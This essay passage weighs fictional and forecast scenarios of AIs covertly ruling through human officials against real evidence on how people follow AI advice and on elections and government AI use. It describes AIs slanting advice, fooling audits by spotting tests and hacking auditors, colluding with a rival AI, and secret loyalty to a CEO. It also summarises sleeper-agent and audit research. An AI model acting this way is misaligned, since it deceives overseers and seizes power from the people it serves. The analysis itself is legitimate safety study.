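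A human liar could manage something like the weapons claim. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American intelligence relied on an Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, who described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. German intelligence, which was handling him, would not let the Americans question him. Colin Powell presented his story to the United Nations as fact, but Curveball had made it up. He didn't need to be unusually persuasive, because his listeners already suspected Iraq and couldn't check his claims. But after the invasion, inspectors looked for the laboratories and found none, and the CIA withdrew his reports in 2004. In the story, the generals would have to discover Agent-5's exaggerations while relying on it for intelligence and weapons.

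The last step, in which officials accept nearly everything, depends almost entirely on whether they can check the advice. Suppose Agent-5 gives an office 500 recommendations in a year and slants five of them, and the staff re-examine a random tenth. The chance that they look at at least one of the slanted five is 41%, high enough to worry a careful schemer. If a reviewer recognises slanted advice only half the time, the chance of catching any falls to 23%. If Agent-5 is so far ahead that nobody can recognise slanted advice, the chance is zero however many recommendations the staff re-examine.

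Officials could also ask another AI. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, OpenBrain's two competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only a month behind it, much as several real companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. A president with three advisers of similar ability could compare their answers and drop one of the advisers.

A second AI is less independent than a second person, though. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. These errors were unintentional, and separately trained AIs might not deliberately slant their advice in the same direction. But agreement between them would be weaker evidence than officials might assume.

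### How readily people follow AI

The plot also assumes that people take an AI's advice, and many do. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (2025), Lennart Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, describe their trial with 2,302 British adults. Some participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with the model GPT-4o, and 75% of them later reported following its advice. Two to three weeks later, they felt no better than people who had chatted with the AI about something else.

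People can therefore follow an AI's advice without evidence that the advice works. However, the participants reported their own behaviour, and much of the advice was presumably easy to follow. Bad advice on missile defence would put more at risk for a minister than a suggestion to walk more would for most people.

*Tailored to you* (2026) found something closer to the habit that Agent-5's users develop. After a week of asking a chatbot for advice, participants were more comfortable asking it than asking any of the humans on a list. After adjusting for their initial answers, they were about 0.6 standard deviations less comfortable asking a friend than the chatbot, 0.7 less for an expert and 1.3 less for an acquaintance. Comfort with asking humans also fell during the week, except among people whose chatbot the researchers had personalised with a survey. Being comfortable asking a chatbot is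 much weaker than depending on it, but the participants had only a week, while officials spend months with Agent-5.

An AI can influence a professional who doesn't consult it. In the experiment reported in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), some patients had access to a chatbot when they saw a doctor. Their doctors prescribed less in categories where overprescribing is common and ordered more diagnostic tests. The doctors found these patients clearer and easier to talk to, although the patients were less inclined to follow the doctors' instructions. An official who refuses to use Agent-5 is in a similar position if aides, colleagues and voters all bring arguments it prepared. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* makes this point about a hostile AI, which could target a person's allies, constituents and social media as well as the person. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely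 persuasive, especially absent mitigations* adds that people who distrust their AI will work more slowly and may lose out to those who trust theirs.

The evidence on officials is more mixed than the evidence on the general public. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite signs that it is wrong. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), with three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, together with other information that cast doubt on it. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The third experiment used 1,345 civil servants and gave the same result. However, it took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to look for benefit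 fraud, so the participants had an unusually good reason to be careful.

Security professionals may even trust algorithms too little. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore asked people to make forecasts and then showed them advice. Ordinary participants gave the advice more weight if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. American national security experts gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary participants did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

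Outside the laboratory, officials have differed in how much they rely on computed risk scores. Spanish police use a program called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman's abuser will attack her again. Officers can raise its score if they think it is too low, but an audit by the Eticas Foundation in 2022 found that they left it unchanged in about 95% of cases. In Kentucky, a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that the judges changed their decisions at first but gradually returned to their old habits.

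The difference may lie in who gets blamed. A Spanish officer who accepts the score can point to it if something goes wrong, while a Kentucky judge who releases a dangerous defendant will be criticized in the newspapers whatever the score was. Judges are also used to making the final decision. If this explanation is right, officials who need protection from blame would follow Agent-5's advice most readily, and independent officials would be harder to persuade, however good the advice was.

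Relying on an adviser can also make it harder to do without one. In 2025 *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* published a study of four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something other than the AI may explain the drop. But if the doctors did lose skill within months, that would make the officials' dependence on Agent-5 easier to believe.

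### AI advisers in real governments

Some leaders began asking chatbots for advice before their governments had set any rules for it. In March 2025, *New Scientist* used freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts to appear on. That August, the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a newspaper he often used chatbots for a second opinion. In December 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which offers commercial AI models to about three million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors.

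These cases show that a head of government can consult an AI that has not won a government contract or passed a security review. They do not amount to rule by advice. Kristersson used the chatbot for a second opinion and could freely ignore it, while Agent-5's users have stopped seeking second opinions.

Albania went furthest in giving an AI a formal position. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's website for public services. In September, Prime Minister Edi Rama put it in his cabinet, in charge of public procurement, the state's purchases from private companies. He promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption" (Tirana Times, *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis*, 2025). When Rama presented his government, opposition members banged on their desks until the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. *Albania's AI-generated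 minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) quotes a line from Diella's speech, that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood".

The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so the chatbot had a title but no legal power of its own. Some months after the appointment, Koha's *Albania created "Diella" to fight corruption*, which summarises a *New York Times* report, described it as helping people apply for public services online. The government expected it to start assessing bids soon. Koha also cites experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations who credited the AI ministry with making tender decisions more efficient and impartial, which is hard to reconcile with Diella not yet assessing bids.

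The agency that built Diella then came under investigation for corruption. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. The suspect contracts do not include Diella's own development. As of August 2026, the director and deputy director had been charged but not indicted, and the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that the actor Anila Bisha is also suing the government for using her face and voice for the avatar without her consent. The government denies any misuse.

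In November 2026 Albania's public broadcaster still called Diella a minister in the headline of Kalemi's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026), which reported on a new system of centralised purchasing. Under Rama's plan, Diella will compile a file on every business from more than 40 public registers and oversee the drafting of specifications, the calculation of price limits and the evaluation of bids. But according to the government's own account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Diella "is being prepared" for this work, and humans will still make the decisions. Rama also boasted that the share of contracts awarded without competition had fallen from 31% in 2012 to 2.4% in 2025, but nearly all of that fall came before Diella existed.

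Diella is thus close to the opposite of Agent-5, since it holds the office while people make the decisions. If it ever does assess bids, whoever maintains it could favour a bidder and let the public believe that an incorruptible machine made the choice. That would be a small-scale case of people ruling covertly through an AI, and the charges against the agency's managers make it less far-fetched.

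Two less famous Albanian projects resemble Agent-5's job more closely. Rama has promised 83 AI assistants for members of parliament, one for each seat his party holds. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member*, they will transcribe sessions, brief members on any they missed and suggest responses during debates, and the government expected them to be working by the end of 2026. A member who skips a debate and reads only the assistant's summary would have trouble noticing what it left out. Albania also uses AI to translate its legislation and align it with European Union law, according to Brojka (2026) in *AI in public Procurement*. A slanted word in a technical regulation is less likely to attract attention than a speech by an avatar.

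### Targets in Iran

The most serious reports of over-reliance come from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. The American military used Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose targets. Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

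*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) describes press reports in which American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, so outsiders can't tell how much the AI contributed. Outdated intelligence could have led to the same strike without it.

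A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, which gives some idea of how closely people could check each one. If 20 teams shared the work around the clock, each would have about 29 minutes per target, enough to read a file but probably not to commission new photographs of a building. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in that strike. Both statements could be true even if officers approved nearly everything the system suggested.

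If the officials are right about over-reliance, it happened because officers had too little time and the system was fast, without a scheming AI or any remarkable persuasion. That supports the part of *AI 2027* in which competition with an enemy weakens human checks. It doesn't support the idea that an AI can slant its advice for months without anyone noticing, since outdated data is an ordinary error.

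The same war offers evidence on whether a government can replace its AI adviser. The day before it began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Agent-5 would therefore have to worry that a government with other suppliers could decide to dismiss it over a political quarrel. But the Pentagon needed months to remove a tool it had used for only a couple of years. Trump gave it six months to phase the models out, and the military was reportedly still using Claude when the bombing started.

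### Slow institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think institutions change far too slowly for anything like Agent-5's rise. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and adopting those products. Adoption takes longest, because people have to rearrange their work. Factories needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, since their owners first had to redesign buildings and production around electric motors. Where mistakes can kill people, regulation and caution slow adoption further.

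They also distinguish capability from power. An AI can be very good at something and still have no authority to do it, because people decide what to let it control. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put less faith in making an AI's goals perfectly safe than in limiting what it can do, with audits, narrow permissions and fail-safes. They expect organisations to demand a record of reliability in minor tasks before trusting an AI with major ones. And they predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. (AI's lead over canvassers in raising donations counts slightly against this prediction, but giving away part of a £1 bonus is a very small sacrifice.)

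Office work in 2025 mostly fitted their account. The British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's AI assistant, and they estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade ran its own evaluation and found no evidence that the saved time had made its staff more productive. Diella also fits their account, since Rama's government was still preparing it for the job more than a year after he announced the end of corruption in tenders.

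In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 gains influence even though institutions are slow to change. Bureaucracy and procurement rules delay the Defense Department's adoption of OpenBrain's models in late 2026, and new medicines still move through the regulator at "excruciatingly slow" speed in 2028. But Agent-5 only needs one company and perhaps a few hundred officials to start talking to it, which doesn't require the whole country to reorganise. The special economic zones avoid the remaining delays by suspending the rules.

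Scott Alexander, one of its five authors, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), written with the AI Futures Project. He argues that chatbots have already spread quickly among professionals, including doctors, because people can use them without waiting for their institutions to approve them. He also thinks that AI that can do its own research would advance too fast for comparisons with electricity to be much use.

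The reply works well against the 40-year timetable, since Kyle and Kristersson consulted chatbots within three years of ChatGPT's release without having to redesign a ministry first. It works less well against the argument about power. A minister can start using an AI in an afternoon, but the minister's decisions still have to get past lawyers, auditors, courts and political opponents, most of whom would like to find a mistake. Agent-5 has to win these people over too, or become so useful to them that they no longer want to look for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor's test of reliability offers little protection against an AI like Agent-5, which would pass it by behaving impeccably in order to gain trust.

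In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), members of the two camps agreed that AI is a normal technology for now, that a strong general AI arriving soon would not be, and that AIs should not make important decisions or control critical systems. They still disagree about how soon strong general AI is likely to arrive, and so about how long institutions have to prepare.

The race ending gives elections less attention than any other check on AI. In October 2027 a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, and many legislators, especially in the opposition, say that stopping it is their top priority. A candidate could campaign on this in the presidential election of November 2028, but the story moves from mid-2028 to 2029 without describing the campaign. Perhaps Agent-5 is advising both candidates by then, and the economy is doing so well that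 neither wants to campaign against AI. But a rejected candidate with nothing to lose would still have good reason to ask who had been writing the government's advice.

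## Putting human figures in office

Agent-5 influences officials who are already in office. In most of the other stories, the AI has to get someone into office first, because the law reserves public office for human beings. An American president must be a natural-born citizen at least 35 years old. Albania's prime minister had to take legal responsibility for the country's AI minister. When a small Japanese party, the Path to Rebirth, announced in 2025 that an AI would lead it, a doctoral student named Koki Okumura became the official leader.

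*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research group Forethought, points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom might refuse an order. It argues that AI could end this dependence, because one person could command a workforce of machines that never refuses. But an AI workforce cannot supply a lawful signature or shake hands with a foreign leader. A ruler who wants to stay hidden still needs somebody to sign, unlike one who seizes power openly.

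The stories find that somebody in four ways.

| Figure | Can appear in person | Can lawfully hold office | Knows who is in charge | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Selene, an invented chairman | No | No | He doesn't exist | Someone insists on meeting him |
| Byerley and Demerzel, robots who pass as men | Yes | Only while nobody can prove what they are | Yes | A medical examination |
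| The Omegas' chosen politicians | Yes | Yes | Apparently not | They change their minds |
| Kastner's president | Yes | Yes | Presumably, in the end | The president rebels |

### An invented chairman

*The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* begins in 2075, when three million people, mostly convicts, exiles and their descendants, live in underground cities on the Moon. An Authority based on Earth governs them and uses one computer to run almost everything, including the telephones. The computer has become self-aware. A technician named Mannie befriends it and calls it Mike. Mike calculates that if the Moon keeps exporting grain, food riots will start in seven years and cannibalism in nine. Mannie, Wyoming Knott (an agitator) and Bernardo de la Paz (an elderly professor) decide to overthrow the Authority with Mike's help.

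The revolution needs a chairman, and few people would risk their lives for a computer, so Mike poses as a man named Adam Selene. Selene is only a voice at first, but more and more party members need to reach him. Shmoop's *The Moon is a Harsh Mistress Chapter 9 Summary* describes how Mike gives him a face, an office and a secretary called Ursula, though Selene can appear only on a screen.

Mike funds the revolution by skimming money and laundering it through LuNoHo, a company that at first exists only in the accounts. Because he keeps the Authority's books, he can hide this more easily than the Omegas can hide their fake film studios from an accountant. LuNoHo later becomes a real business. After the uprising it runs everything the Authority used to run, and its chairman is also the new government's finance minister.

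The conspirators hold an election while Mannie and the professor are away on Earth. Wyoming and Mike first list the people they want in a Congress of 300, and Mike telephones each of them as Selene. Selene announces the vote only after these calls. Opponents have ten days to organise, and more than 2,000 candidates split the vote. Voters tell a bank clerk their choice, the clerk types it into a computer, and the totals arrive within minutes of the polls closing.

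Mannie, who didn't know he was a candidate, wins with 7,000 votes against fewer than 1,000 for his nearest rival. He wonders whether the true figure was 700, or just his family and friends. About 86% of the candidates on the conspirators' list win, close to what Mike had predicted. Shmoop's *Chapter 21 Summary* treats this as a hint that Mike rigged the count. Nobody in the story can check, because spoken votes leave nothing to recount. But the conspirators had prepared well and may have won honestly.

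Selene enters office without standing for election. A congressman suggests, in a speech the professor probably wrote, that Congress honour Selene with a seat, and Selene becomes a minister and special adviser to the prime minister. In the version serialised in *If* magazine, Mannie admits that the original conspirators were still running things on Mike's advice. Congress could not defeat them on anything important, and they let it win other votes for show.

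But Congress then does something they hadn't planned. A supposedly harmless committee studies forms of government in the library, and in September the whole Congress turns itself into a constitutional convention. The professor is shocked but cannot stop it, because Congress, though full of chosen members, is using its formal powers under the rules he wrote.

When troops from Earth invade, Mike and the professor give Selene a hero's death, which explains why nobody will ever meet him.

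Half of this deception has become easy. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup sent criminals about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including an apparent finance chief, were AI-generated fakes. But the criminals imitated people the employee expected to see and had to fool one company only briefly, whereas Selene is a stranger who has to fool a whole society for months.

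A false alarm in Britain suggests how an invented candidate might fare. After the 2024 general election, people suspected that Mark Matlock, a Reform UK candidate in south London, was an AI creation, because his photograph looked artificial and few people seemed to have met him. Matlock was real and had been ill with pneumonia. More than 1,700 people had voted for him, so some voters plainly don't need to meet a candidate. But reporters tracked him down within days, even though he had lost, and a winner would also have had to come to the House of Commons to take an oath.

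### A machine that passes as a man

Asimov's "Evidence" (1946) explains how Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator of "The Evitable Conflict", entered politics. Byerley is a district attorney running for mayor. His opponent, Francis Quinn, claims that a car accident crippled the real Byerley, who then built a humanoid robot to take his place. Nobody has seen the candidate eat or sleep. He bites an apple that Susan Calvin offers him, but this doesn't prove he is human, because a robot could be built with a stomach. Quinn sends someone to X-ray him secretly, but Byerley is wearing a device that fogs the film. He says he is defending his right to privacy, which he keeps unless someone proves he is a robot.

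Calvin suggests a test based on the Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human being. Breaking a law would prove that Byerley is human, but obeying them all would prove nothing, since a very good man would obey them too. At a speech broadcast around the world, a heckler climbs onto the stage and dares Byerley to hit him. Byerley does, Calvin declares him human, and he wins the election.

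Afterwards Byerley admits that his own campaign spread the rumour that he couldn't hit a man, to provoke a challenge. Calvin then points out that her test had a gap, because a robot could hit the heckler without breaking the First Law if the heckler was also a robot. She comes to believe that Byerley was a robot, but she can never be sure, because he has his body destroyed at death.

If Calvin's suspicion is right, the official in "The Evitable Conflict" who investigates the Machines on humanity's behalf, and who plans to keep the Machines' opponents out of executive posts, is himself a robot. She would not mind, because she thinks a robot would be incapable of cruelty or injustice and so would make an ideal ruler.

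Asimov returned to the idea in *Prelude to Foundation* (1988), set some twenty thousand years later. Eto Demerzel, first minister to the galactic emperor Cleon I, is R. Daneel Olivaw, a robot from Asimov's early detective novels. He also poses as a journalist, Chetter Hummin, who warns the mathematician Hari Seldon that Demerzel is hunting him. Seldon flees and develops his science of predicting history, which is what Demerzel wanted. In the sequel, *Forward the Foundation* (1993), a politician accuses Demerzel of being a robot. Demerzel laughs at the question in public, and people accept the laugh as proof that he is human without having him examined, as they did with Byerley's punch. The accuser is discredited.

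Demerzel's position suits a hidden ruler better than Byerley's, because an emperor performs the ceremonies and takes most of the blame, and a first minister doesn't have to win elections. But Demerzel never ages, so he needs a new identity every few decades.

Both plots need a body that passes for human up close, and nobody has built one. Even a robot that walked well would have to eat at fund-raising dinners and see a doctor. Tegmark and Kastner set their stories close to the present and use humans instead of robots.

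### Choosing the candidates

The Omegas' news channels build support for seven slogans: democracy, tax cuts, cuts to government social services, cuts to military spending, free trade, open borders and socially responsible companies. In the Nautilus text, the slogans share the purpose of weakening everyone who held power before. Tax cuts, spending cuts and open borders shrink what a state can do. Companies that the Omegas secretly own take over the services that governments drop. More democracy helps the Omegas because they are better than anyone else at winning elections.

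Each slogan has sincere supporters, so the politicians don't have to know about the plot. Prometheus picks suitable people and grooms them as candidates. Their parties claim the centre, attack the right as greedy and warlike and the left as addicted to taxes, and win by landslides.

A group of companies then founds the Humanitarian Alliance, supposedly to coordinate its members' charitable projects. It pays people to work on schools, health care and housing, and many of them become more loyal to it than to their governments. National budgets shrink until the Alliance's exceeds all of them combined. By then elections make little difference, because governments have hardly anything left to decide. A few dictators refuse to be bought, and coups or uprisings remove them.

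Tegmark argues that this is affordable because the poorest half of humanity earned about 4% of the world's income before Prometheus, so doubling their income would cost another 4%. World output in 2017 was about $80 trillion, so this would come to about $3.2 trillion a year, nearly ninety times what the Omegas' streaming site takes in. The plan therefore depends on their later technology companies earning more than any business ever has.

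The election campaigns in these stories are less convincing. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2018) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. The experiments measured how American voters responded to visits, calls, letters and advertisements. The paper's best estimate of the effect on whom people vote for in a general election is zero. Early contact sometimes changed minds, but the change had faded by election day.

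They did find effects in primaries and referendums, where voters can't rely on a party label. This would help a hidden kingmaker, because a primary decides who the candidate will be. In *What Happens When Extremists Win Primaries?* (2015), Andrew Hall compared American congressional districts where an extreme candidate had narrowly beaten a moderate with districts where the moderate had narrowly won. Nominating the extremist lowered the party's general-election vote share by 9 to 13 percentage points.

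So Prometheus's skill at choosing candidates is a more believable source of power than its skill at campaigning. But the gain is limited, because a party that already nominates moderates can't win another ten points by choosing one.

Campaign spending helps candidates less than people often assume. Well-funded campaigns usually win, but donors also prefer likely winners, so a simple comparison exaggerates the effect of money. To avoid this problem, Steven Levitt studied American congressional races in which the same two candidates met more than once. He found in 1994 that spending an extra $100,000, in 1990 dollars, added at most about a third of a percentage point to a candidate's vote share. In 2020 Michael Bloomberg spent about $1 billion of his own money on the Democratic presidential primaries and won only American Samoa.

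Donors who stay in the background may do better. Fairshake, a fund financed mainly by cryptocurrency companies, spent about $10 million on advertisements against Katie Porter in California's 2024 Senate primary. The advertisements didn't mention cryptocurrency. Porter lost, although she might have lost without them. Fairshake had to disclose its donors, but some American non-profit groups can pay for political advertisements without publicly naming their donors, and the Omegas would surely use such groups.

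Money also buys access to politicians already in office. In an experiment published in 2016, Kalla and Broockman had a campaign group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings with its local members. When the request revealed that those members were donors, senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend. The Omegas give generously to local politicians, so they would probably get similar access.

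This does not amount to landslides everywhere, but a party can win a landslide in seats with a modest share of the vote. Emmanuel Macron founded a centrist party in April 2016 and became president of France in May 2017. A month later the party won 308 of the 577 seats in the National Assembly, although it and its ally had received only 32% of the first-round vote. It had chosen its candidates from some 19,000 applicants, and about half of those chosen had never held elected office. A new centrist party with divided opponents on both sides can thus take control of a parliament in just over a year without superhuman help.

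Macron's party also shows that chosen candidates can later leave. By May 2020, so many of its deputies had left that it lost its majority. The Omegas would have the same trouble with sincere politicians, who might notice that the Alliance was replacing their governments and object.

Tegmark's better explanation for the landslides is that most people's lives improve. In *Government Transfers and Political Support* (2011), Marco Manacorda, Edward Miguel and Andrea Vigorito studied a programme in Uruguay that paid cash to very poor households. They compared families just poor enough to qualify with families just above the limit. Those who got the money were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to prefer the current government to the previous one. But Kosuke Imai, Gary King and Carlos Velasco Rivera (2020) found no such effect in two large Mexican experiments with public programmes. The Alliance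 offers far more than either country did, including jobs, so its effect could well be larger. Voters would still have to credit the right politicians, which the Omegas ensure by letting local politicians share the praise.

An AI could change the vote count instead of persuading voters. In "Prophets", a 2014 episode of *Person of Interest*, a pollster named Simon Lee can't understand why his forecast for the New York governor's race was wrong. The AI Samaritan has rigged the election, and Lee's search for an explanation puts his life in danger. A real pollster would have trouble convincing anyone that a missed forecast was a sign of fraud, because polls in governors' races miss by about five points on average.

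Paper ballots, which Heinlein's Moon doesn't have, are a bigger obstacle. New Yorkers mark ballots that a scanner reads, and officials check 3% of the machines by hand. Suppose the state has 5,000 machines and Samaritan alters 100 of them, which could change the result only in a very close race. If officials check 150 at random, they have about a 95% chance of including at least one altered machine. Samaritan would have to control which machines they picked or who did the checking.

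A few candidates have openly promised to let an AI decide. Michihito Matsuda came third with about 9% of the vote in the 2018 mayoral election in Tama, a city in western Tokyo. In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, on a promise to follow a chatbot called VIC, and won 327 of about 11,000 votes. That same year, the businessman Steve Endacott stood for the British parliament as the human representative of "AI Steve" and came last with 179 votes.

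Takahiro Anno, an engineer who let an AI avatar answer questions about his policies but made the decisions himself, did better with voters. He received more than 150,000 votes for governor of Tokyo in 2024 and won a seat in Japan's upper house a year later. These races are too different for a fair comparison, and unknown candidates usually lose regardless of what they promise. Still, the results suggest why a fictional AI would prefer to stay hidden. They can't show how its candidate would do if nobody knew about the AI, because that candidate would look like any other politician.

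### The power behind a president

Alex Kastner's scenario for the AI Futures Project, published in October 2025, uses a president who needs no grooming by a secret society. It rests on four assumptions:

1. Developers learn to give AIs the goals they intend.
2. Checking what goals an AI has remains harder than giving it goals, so nobody catches the plot.
3. One company in one country has a commanding lead.
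4. The head of that company wants power and takes the chance when it comes.

OpenBrain's chief executive wants AI to cure diseases, but he also fears that a panicking government will nationalise his company or push him aside. So in August 2027 he has an AI make the company's next models secretly loyal to him. The government does step in, and an oversight committee takes away much of his formal power, but by then this hardly matters. The AI frightens ambitious committee members out of bidding for control themselves, and it builds a successor with the same loyalty.

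By late 2028 almost everyone ambitious takes advice from Agent-5. It helps them all with speeches and posts, but it gives the chief executive and his allies more help and quietly sabotages his rivals at important moments. A politician close to the chief executive wins the presidency and makes him a special adviser. He then replaces the president's other advisers one by one with his own people. When China wants to divide up the Earth and space, its diplomats settle the terms with him before the two presidents meet to shake hands.

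Kastner compares the chief executive to a shogun, one of the military rulers who governed Japan while an emperor kept the throne. The Tokugawa shoguns ruled this way for more than 250 years, and everybody knew who held power. The public in Kastner's story also finds out, first joking about the chief executive's dominance and then accepting it. Agent-5 sets the pace of this change to keep protest low. Covert rule is only a stage in this story, which makes it easier to believe than the Omegas' permanent disguise.

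A person can rule through someone else in office without AI. Bidzina Ivanishvili, Georgia's richest man, was prime minister for about a year from October 2012. His opponents and many foreign observers think he has run the country through his party ever since, and two later prime ministers had worked for his companies. The arrangement can also fail. Rafael Correa, the president of Ecuador, helped his former deputy Lenín Moreno succeed him in 2017. Within a year, Moreno held a referendum that barred Correa from running again.

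A secretly loyal AI would make a revolt like Moreno's much harder. The president's staff, the army and the press would all be using the same AI, so a president who wanted to break free would have to plan it without the best adviser available. Forethought adds that a leader might get such loyalty openly, for example through a military AI trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear instruction about which comes first.

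The third and fourth assumptions are the easiest to judge. Several companies were competing closely at the start of 2026, which makes a commanding lead less likely, although one could still pull ahead. Kastner leaves readers to decide how likely a power-hungry chief executive is. There have been plenty of ambitious men in history, but one of them would have to get the opportunity.

Kastner admits that the first two assumptions are in tension, because developers who can't tell what an AI wants will struggle to know whether they have given it the right goals. Both could hold if training works reliably but the AI can recognise a test and behave well in it, or if good enough tests exist but the company fails to run them. Kastner thinks the first assumption may well be false, and notes that safety researchers at the leading companies doubt it more than most of the industry does.

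Research so far only partly supports the second assumption. Forethought cites "sleeper agents", experimental models that hide their aims until they can act on them. In the best-known experiment, from 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behavior. But a behavior tied to a date is much simpler than loyalty to a person, which an AI would have to apply in situations nobody had foreseen.

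Audits have also had some success. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that succeeded could examine the model's inner workings and training data as well as talk to it, while the fourth could only talk to it. Outside auditors would therefore need much more access than an ordinary customer has, and the AI they faced would be far more capable than this one. Forethought recommends such audits. It also recommends that governments buy critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one compromised model can't be in all of them.

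The AI Futures Project estimates a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive becomes dictator, assuming no AI takes over first. For someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 50%, the overall chance is half that, or 1% to 10%. The estimate excludes groups of conspirators, and including them would raise it. The figures are guesses by people who know the subject, with no record of similar cases to support them.

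The chief executive can't be sure of his position either, because he couldn't tell a loyal AI from one that meant to discard him later. Kastner hopes this uncertainty will deter anyone tempted to try. Forethought thinks a coup with a deceptive AI might succeed for a while, until the AI took power for itself.

Algis Budrys, who wrote *Michaelmas*, raised the same doubt about Heinlein's novel when he reviewed it in 1966. Mannie believes that Mike helped with the revolution out of friendship and that the bombing destroyed its mind. Budrys suggested that Mike might have been using the humans all along to improve its own situation, and that it stopped talking to them once it had what it wanted.

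## Dealing with rival AI systems

A chief executive can't tell whether his AI is loyal, but another AI of similar ability might be able to. The second AI might also warn the public or try to rule in the first one's place. Stories of covert rule therefore have to explain why no equal rival exists, or why any such rival keeps quiet.

### Four ways to avoid a rival

In Tegmark's tale nobody else has anything like Prometheus, and years pass without another company finding the same method.

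Kastner's OpenBrain leads by three to six months. Its chief executive doesn't think that is enough, because weaker AIs still compete for influence and Agent-5 has to be careful around them. In early 2028 OpenBrain lobbies the government to pool all American AI computing in one project, supposedly to stay ahead of China. The President does so under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets him direct private industry for national defence. Officials describe the result as something like an equal partnership, but Agent-5 runs in every data centre.

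In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the heads of the other companies are suspicious of Agent-5, and the government lets the companies' AIs audit it. Agent-5 recognises the tests, rearranges its internal workings so that weaker AIs can't read them, and hacks the auditors' equipment. The audits find nothing, and officials attribute the remaining complaints to envy.

The four Machines in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" are equally capable, and they agree. The failures that worry Byerley occur in at least three of the four Regions, so if Calvin is right, several Machines adopted the same policy towards the Society for Humanity. The story never shows them discussing it, and they may not have needed to, because the same company built all four around the same First Law and each takes account of the others' results.

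Agents that think alike divide up work poorly. In the experiment reported in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine AI agents each chose between two services. To finish all eight possible jobs, a group had to send at least six requests to service A and at least two to service B. If all nine reason identically and choose A, they finish only six jobs because none of them uses B. Groups did better when each agent received a different number in its input than when all nine received the same one.

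Asimov's Machines have different inputs, since each handles its own Region. They could plausibly all decide, without communicating, to remove their enemies. To decide which Region should go short of mercury, all four would have to communicate or already follow the same rule.

### The Consensus-1 bargain

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-5's rival is DeepCent-2, a Chinese company's AI that is mildly superhuman in early 2028. Only DeepCent-2 understands what Agent-5 is doing in Washington, because it would do the same. It could warn Beijing, but instead the two AIs agree to support each other against the humans, although their goals differ.

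Both then encourage an arms race. By 2029 the two countries have so many new weapons that they want a way out, and the AIs propose one, a joint successor called Consensus-1. It works like this:

1. The AIs settle on a compromise between their own goals. The governments believe they are getting an AI that wants both America and China to flourish.
2. The AIs design Consensus-1 and its hardware together, so that each can check the other's work.
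3. Each country replaces its old AI with Consensus-1 in stages, under international monitoring.
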